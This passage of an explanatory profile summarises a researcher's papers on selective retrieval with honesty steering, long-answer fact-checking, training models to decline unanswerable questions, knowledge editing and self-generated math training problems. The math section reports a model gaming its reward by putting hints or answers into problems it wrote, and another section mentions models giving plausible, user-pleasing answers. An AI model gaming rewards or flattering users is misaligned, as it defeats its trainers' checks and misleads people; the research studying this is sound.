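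*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the three categories to AI agents and treats a clash between an agent's saved memories and its stored instructions as a special case of inter-context conflict. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), seven models still fell short on a set of 5,781 conflicts within the supplied text, partly because they favoured evidence that came earlier.

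Guo also worked on search engines that write an answer instead of listing links. *Evaluating Robustness of Generative Search Engine on Adversarial Factual Questions* (2024) found that retrieval could make answers more prone to factual error. That is a reason to retrieve selectively, which is the aim of CtrlA, Guo's main paper from Huawei on the subject.

### CtrlA: deciding when to look something up

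Earlier systems for selective retrieval searched when the model seemed uncertain, for instance when it gave its next word a low probability. Liu and colleagues argue that this signal can mislead. A model may give the reply "I don't know" a high probability even though it needs to search. It may have an answer stored but many ways to phrase it, which looks like uncertainty. It may also write something plausible that pleases the user but doesn't reflect what it has stored.

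CtrlA therefore works on the model's internal states. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers holds a vector for each token. To find a direction for honesty, the researchers take a set of true and false statements and run each through the model twice. One run begins with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, the other with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. For token $k$ at layer $l$, they subtract one vector from the other:

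$$v_k^{l}=r_k^{l,+}-r_k^{l,-}$$

The statement is the same both times, so the difference comes from the instruction. The researchers apply principal component analysis to the differences from all the statements to find the main direction along which they vary. This gives one honesty vector per layer, $v_h^l$. A second set of statements, with "confident" and "unconfident" in the instructions, gives the confidence vectors $v_c^l$.

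When the model answers a question, CtrlA adds a little of the honesty vector to each token's state:

$$\hat r_k^{\,l}=r_k^{l}+\lambda v_h^{l}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength, and the main experiments use 0.3. At the same time, CtrlA measures how far each state points in the direction of confidence, averaged over the $L$ layers:

$$m_k=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(r_k^{l})^{\top}v_c^{l}$$

It then rescales this number against those of the earlier tokens and subtracts a threshold. If the result is below zero, CtrlA treats the token as unconfident. It considers only new information, so it ignores words like "the" and anything that has already appeared. If any remaining token is unconfident, CtrlA starts a search.

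Suppose the question is where a chemist was born, and the model writes "She was born in Lyon in 1911", with a negative score for "Lyon". CtrlA then pauses the answer to search for documents. The query can be the original question plus the sentence without "Lyon", which keeps a possible mistake out of the search, or the model can write a new query to check the sentence. The model then rewrites the sentence using the retrieved documents and continues its answer.

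With Mistral-7B, a small open model, CtrlA answered 76.4% of the questions in the TriviaQA test correctly. The model alone scored 53.8%, a single search before answering raised that to 62.7%, and the best earlier selective method reached 72.4%. On PopQA, CtrlA scored 61.8%, compared with 25.7% for the model alone and 51.9% with a single search. But the PopQA result relied heavily on web search, and CtrlA's best score was 44.1% when it could search only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

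In a small direct test, the confidence signal correctly classified 89 of 100 questions, half of them answerable and half unanswerable. The evidence for honesty steering is weaker. Without it, CtrlA scored 58.5% on PopQA, and telling the model to be honest raised that to 60.2%, about half the gain from steering. On ASQA, a test with longer answers, steering raised the share of reference answers found only from 36.8% to 37.0%. The vector may also represent playing an honest character rather than honesty itself, since the instructions ask the model to pretend.

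Liu and colleagues report that CtrlA searched less often than DRAGIN, a rival method, but this was true on only one of two tests of questions that require several facts. On that test, CtrlA averaged 2.01 searches and DRAGIN 2.84. On the other, CtrlA searched slightly more, averaging 3.28 searches to DRAGIN's 3.02. CtrlA gave better answers on both tests.

### Scoring a long answer

A biography or an essay may contain dozens of statements, some right and some wrong. The usual way to score its accuracy is to break it into small claims, look for evidence on each and count how many the evidence supports. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined the 57 claims that one such system, SAFE, had drawn from a 19-sentence answer and judged 39 of them faulty. Many repeated each other, and one, "The implications are significant", was impossible to check.

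They blame extracting claims one sentence at a time. Their own system, FaStFact, has a language model extract all the checkable claims at once from a chunk of many sentences, or even the whole answer. In the same pass, the model labels each claim from memory as supported, not supported or irrelevant, or with a hedged label such as "likely supported". FaStFact skips the search only if the label is definite and the model gave it a probability above a set threshold.

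For each remaining claim, FaStFact searches the web and fetches whole pages, which average about 7,000 words. Earlier systems mostly relied on the snippets in search results, which average about 24 words. A keyword search then picks out the relevant passages, and a language model reads them and judges the claim. In an example from the published version, *FastFact*, a model's short biography of a rabbi yields three claims. One has a confidence of 0.9, so FaStFact doesn't search for evidence. It searches for evidence on the other two, which have confidences of 0.2 and 0.5, then refutes one and finds too little evidence for the other.

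The final score combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a measure of whether the answer contains the right amount of information:

$$R=\frac{2}{1+e^{\gamma|S-K'|}}$$

$S$ is the number of supported claims, $K'$ is the number that human annotators think the system should extract from that answer, and $\gamma$ sets how steep the penalty is. $R$ is 1 when $S$ equals $K'$ and falls as $S$ moves further above or below it. SAFE's formula penalises only too few supported claims, so a system that extracts the same fact five times can raise the score. The new formula requires someone to count the claims in each answer by hand.

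Wan and her co-authors tested FaStFact on 400 long answers with human annotations. Its verdicts matched the annotators' exact labels for 85.3% of the claims, and for 92.9% when the only options were supported, not supported and irrelevant. The annotations put the average score of the answers at 0.792. All the systems in the comparison used the same underlying language model:

| System | Average score | Average error in number of claims | Tokens per answer |
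|---|---|---|---|
| FaStFact | 0.780 | 3.35 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 7.32 | 22,848 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | 21.26 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 14.28 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | 9.09 | 4,480 |

FaStFact came closest to the human score and cost about a ninth as much as SAFE. FacTool cost even less, but it rated nearly everything as correct.

The gap of 0.012 between FaStFact and the annotators understates FaStFact's error, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. FaStFact scored biographies higher than the annotators did (0.677 against 0.522) and a set of essays and open-ended questions lower (0.774 against 0.889). The comparison may also favour FaStFact because the annotators seem to have worked from its list of claims. The paper's counts suggest this, as they show how many claims the annotators removed, added, revised or left alone.

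Others were trying to make checking more efficient at the same time. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained one small model to extract and check all the claims in a single pass, which made it 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. *ElementCheck* (2026) includes both newer systems in its comparison.

FaStFact has the same main steps as the framework Guo had set out at Cambridge: find the claims, retrieve evidence and give a verdict. It adapts its labels for conflicting and insufficient evidence from AVeriTeC. Unlike a human fact-checker, who looks for claims worth the effort, FaStFact selects every claim it can check. It also accepts a verdict from the model's memory if the model is confident enough, whereas AVeriTeC gives no credit for a correct verdict without adequate evidence.

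## What does he work on at HKUST (Guangzhou)?

Guo is an assistant professor in the Data Science and Analytics Thrust of HKUST (Guangzhou) and an affiliated assistant professor at HKUST in Hong Kong. According to Xinhua's *Hong Kong university fosters interdisciplinary education model* (2026), the Guangzhou university opened in 2022 with "hubs" and "thrusts" in place of schools and departments. It has four hubs and 16 thrusts. Guo's thrust belongs to the Information Hub and combines statistics, machine learning, optimisation and computer science. His home page still listed this post in May 2026, and there is no sign that he has moved since.

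On his page for applicants, Guo writes that after his early work on semantics he shifted his attention "toward knowledge and reasoning". By knowledge he means both what a language model has stored and what it can look up. He considers fact-checking and question answering applications of this, and lists FEVEROUS, AVeriTeC, Pinocchio and CtrlA under knowledge. In reasoning, he is most interested in mathematics and programming, and he has co-organised a workshop on AI for mathematics. He also lists long documents, more efficient ways to train and run models, and using models to evaluate other models' output.

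The page invites PhD students to start in autumn 2026. Guo wants the group to focus on a few areas and promises each student an individual meeting at least once a week. He cares more about attitude than academic pedigree because, in his view, "most research on LLMs is not rocket science". We found no talk or interview in which he discusses AI risk, safety or governance.

### What the papers are about

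As of April 2026, his own list, *Publications*, had 31 entries for 2025 and 2026. Each entry counts once in the table, under the main aim stated in its title and abstract.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, including mathematics and logic | 12 |
| Factuality, knowledge and fact-checking | 8 |
| Efficiency of training and running models | 6 |
| Code | 3 |
| Other | 2 |

Some papers could go in other categories. One about shortening a model's reasoning is counted here as efficiency, and a benchmark on reasoning about time is counted as reasoning, though it also tests knowledge. Moving either would not change the order. The dates are also a little misleading, since CtrlA is listed under 2025 but comes from Guo's time at Huawei.

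The next parts cover five of the eight papers in the second row: FaStFact, CtrlA, DebateQA and two on stored and time-dependent facts. A sixth, CiteCheck, is a Chinese dataset for testing whether a cited source supports a statement. Only AVerImaTeC and ClimateViz continue the Cambridge work of checking claims against evidence.

The ACL Anthology, an online archive of language-processing papers, lists seven more of his papers from 2026. Three are about reasoning, and only one comes close to the topic of factuality. It is about ways to stop models that process images from describing things that are not in them.

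Guo's Anthology author page lists Andreas Vlachos as his most frequent co-author, with 11 shared entries, followed by Michael Schlichtkrull with 10 and Oana Cocarascu, another FEVER organiser, with nine. Each total includes six volumes of workshop proceedings that Guo edited with them. Without those, Guo's doctoral supervisor, Wei Lu, comes first with six papers, ahead of Vlachos with five.

The Anthology doesn't cover the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so it omits AVeriTeC and AVerImaTeC, which Guo wrote with Vlachos. It also undercounts his papers with newer collaborators. Zhicheng Yang, who works on reasoning, has four papers with him on the 2025–26 list but only one in the Anthology.

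### Training a model to decline

A model can avoid some false statements by declining questions that have no answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to do this for facts that change over time. Guo wrote the paper with Xinyu Zhou, who had also worked on FaStFact, and with researchers in Shanghai and Tübingen.

Their test, TimeQA, pairs a long document with a question tied to a date. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the correct response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. The easy questions mostly give explicit dates, while the hard ones use vaguer phrases such as "early 1980s".

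The training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. OpenAI's o1 wrote the examples, and the researchers kept about 3,200 that ended in the right answer. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question, a rule scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. An answer gets 0.5 points for following the required format, plus

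$$R_{\text{ans}}(o,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } o \text{ and } a \text{ are both "No Answer"}\\ \text{ROUGE-L}(o,a)+\text{EM}(o,a) & \text{if neither is}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $o$ is the model's answer and $a$ is the correct one. ROUGE-L runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the two share words in the same order. EM, for "exact match", is 1 if they are identical and 0 if not. Inventing an answer therefore earns nothing here, and neither does declining a question that has one.

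The rule favours answering, because a perfect answer earns 2 points and a correct refusal only 1. If a model's answer is certain to be right whenever a right answer exists, and $p$ is the chance that none exists, answering earns $2(1-p)$ on average and declining earns $p$. Declining therefore scores higher only when $p$ is above two-thirds.

After both stages, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, got 43.4% of the easy questions and 35.8% of the hard ones exactly right. GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, scored 40.0% and 30.0% with the same documents, and 45.2% and 34.1% when the documents were cut down to the relevant period. OpenAI's o4-mini, also without special training, beat Qwen2.5-1.5B on both sets, with 44.1% and 37.1%.

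Both stages were necessary. Reinforcement learning failed without the worked examples, and ordinary fine-tuning on TimeQA's answers left the same small model below 4% on both sets.

The results on declining to answer are less encouraging. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models overconfident. They declined fewer questions that had answers, but invented more answers to questions that had none. On the easy set, reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct refusals by 20% over fine-tuning. On the hard set, however, the model avoided declining and invented far more answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising an unanswerable question there is harder than speculating. The lopsided reward may also contribute.

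The share of training questions that have no answer also matters. Only 12.4% of the easy questions have none, and a model trained on that mix rarely declined to answer. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, the model declined every question.

The skill also did not carry over from TimeQA to other subjects. The study included 1,531 unanswerable questions from SQuAD, a reading test that does not emphasize dates. Before training, the small model correctly declined 1,266 of them, though it also declined 1,047 questions that had answers. After reinforcement learning on the easy set, which was meant to teach it when to decline, it correctly declined only 11 and almost never declined a SQuAD question at all.

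### Editing a fact and what follows from it

Some wrong answers come from outdated facts in the model. Retraining a large model to correct a few facts is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes selected weights instead. It works fairly well for questions about the edited fact, but less well when that fact is one step towards the answer.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from. The example is not meant to be accurate (Trumbo played baseball). The model has stored that he plays basketball and that basketball comes from the United States. An edit changes his sport to football, which the example traces to Italy. The edited model should now answer Italy, but it may still answer the United States. Guo is one of the paper's two corresponding authors, and most of the team is at HKUST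 (Guangzhou).

Their explanation concerns the feed-forward network, a part of every layer in a language model. Its output is a sum over many neurons:

$$F=\sum_{k}m_k v_k,\qquad m_k=\sigma(u_k\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that reaches the network, and $u_k$ is the pattern to which neuron $k$ responds. The function $\sigma$ turns the match between the two into a strength $m_k$, and the neuron adds its own vector $v_k$ to the output with that strength. To measure how much a neuron contributes to an answer $w$, the researchers calculate

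$$I(v)=\log p(w\mid h+v)-\log p(w\mid h)$$

which is the rise in the log-probability of $w$ when the neuron's vector $v$ joins the rest of the model's state, $h$.

Yang and colleagues call neurons that raise this probability directly "value neurons". "Query neurons" contain little information about the final answer but activate value neurons in later layers. In the example, the query neurons for "basketball" activate the value neurons for "United States". Editing only one of these groups can leave the old route partly in place.

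To test this, the researchers switched off the 100 most important query neurons in one layer of GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Its performance on two-step questions fell by 46.2%, and by 61.9% when they did the same in another layer. The number of active value neurons in the three relevant layers fell from 77 to 17, while other value neurons changed little.

ACE, short for Attribution-Controlled Knowledge Editing, uses such scores to find the layers where the two kinds of neuron matter most. It then edits the value layers, followed by the query layers. It changes the weights using an existing editor, PMET, so the main novelty is the choice of where to edit.

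The test set has questions that the unedited models answered almost perfectly. The table shows how often the edited models gave the new answer to a multi-step question:

| Editor | GPT-J (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 35.04 | 28.79 |
| MEMIT | 38.58 | 18.67 |
| PMET | 37.01 | 20.78 |
| ACE | 46.45 | 58.24 |

The paper's main gains, 9.44% on GPT-J and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B, are percentage-point improvements over PMET. Compared with the best competing method for each model, the gains are 7.87 and 29.45 points. On GPT-J, ACE's advantage comes from questions in which several facts change. When only one fact changed, ACE scored 45.3% and MEMIT scored 64.3%. On Qwen3-8B, ACE scored highest throughout. Yang and colleagues attribute the older methods' poor results on Qwen3-8B to their fixed editing positions, since the model's important layers shift with the type of fact.

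Models edited with ACE gave the new version of a fact more than 99% of the time when asked about it directly, but used it correctly in multi-step questions only about half the time, so much of the original problem remains. Skipping the two most important value layers lowered ACE's multi-step score by 27% on GPT-J and 40% on Qwen3-8B. Skipping the two most important query layers lowered it by 11% and 19%, so the query layers help, but less than the value layers.

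### New problems from old solutions

*Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is about mathematical reasoning. Guo is a corresponding author with two researchers from Microsoft, where the first authors were interns. The paper starts from a drawback of reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. A model that sees the same problems repeatedly learns to reproduce the solutions that earned a reward, and its attempts become more and more alike. It gets better at solving a problem on the first try (Pass@1), but the share of problems it can solve at least once in many tries (Pass@k) stops rising.

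New problems would help, but only if their answers are known. The method, called SvS, has the model write new problems from its own correct solutions, so that the original answers still apply. Suppose the original problem is to find the longer side of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20 and an area of 24. The model solves it by finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 24, the larger of which is 6. It might then write a new problem, which is to find the larger of two numbers with that sum and product. The answer is still 6. SvS does this only for problems that the model solves sometimes but not often.

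The model then tries to solve each new problem several times. At first, Liang and colleagues rewarded it for writing any problem that led to the original answer at least once. The model exploited this by putting heavy hints, or even the answer, into the problem. They therefore changed the reward for a new problem $\hat{x}$ to

$$R(\hat{x})=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_{\text{low}}\le \text{Acc}(\hat{x})\le c_{\text{high}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

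where $\text{Acc}(\hat{x})$ is the share of attempts that reach the original answer, and the two limits exclude problems that the model always or never solves. The test is indirect, because a badly worded problem could still pass if enough attempts happened to arrive at the old answer.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 problems and tested it on two years of the American competition AIME. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on one try, averaged over 32 attempts, and at least once in 32:

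| Training | 2024, one try | 2024, 32 tries | 2025, one try | 2025, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.8 | 52.5 | 30.0 | 42.4 |
| Standard, for longer | 31.7 | 57.0 | 31.3 | 48.0 |
| Extra attempts at difficult problems | 28.7 | 64.2 | 26.8 | 54.6 |
| SvS | 39.3 | 70.8 | 40.5 | 65.2 |

The two middle rows test whether SvS helps only because the model gets more practice. Extra attempts at difficult problems account for more than half of the gain over 32 tries, but they don't improve the first try. The new problems seem to help beyond the extra practice. But each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even the gain of 22.8 points amounts to about seven problems.

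But SvS did slightly worse than standard training on the harder part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. It scored 75.6% on MATH-500, whose answers can be fractions or formulas, while standard training scored 87.0%. Liang and colleagues think the model had overfitted to whole numbers, the only kind of answer in the 17,000 training problems. Adding 8,000 problems with other kinds of answer raised the MATH-500 score to 88.6%, but the paper has no standard training run on the enlarged set for comparison.
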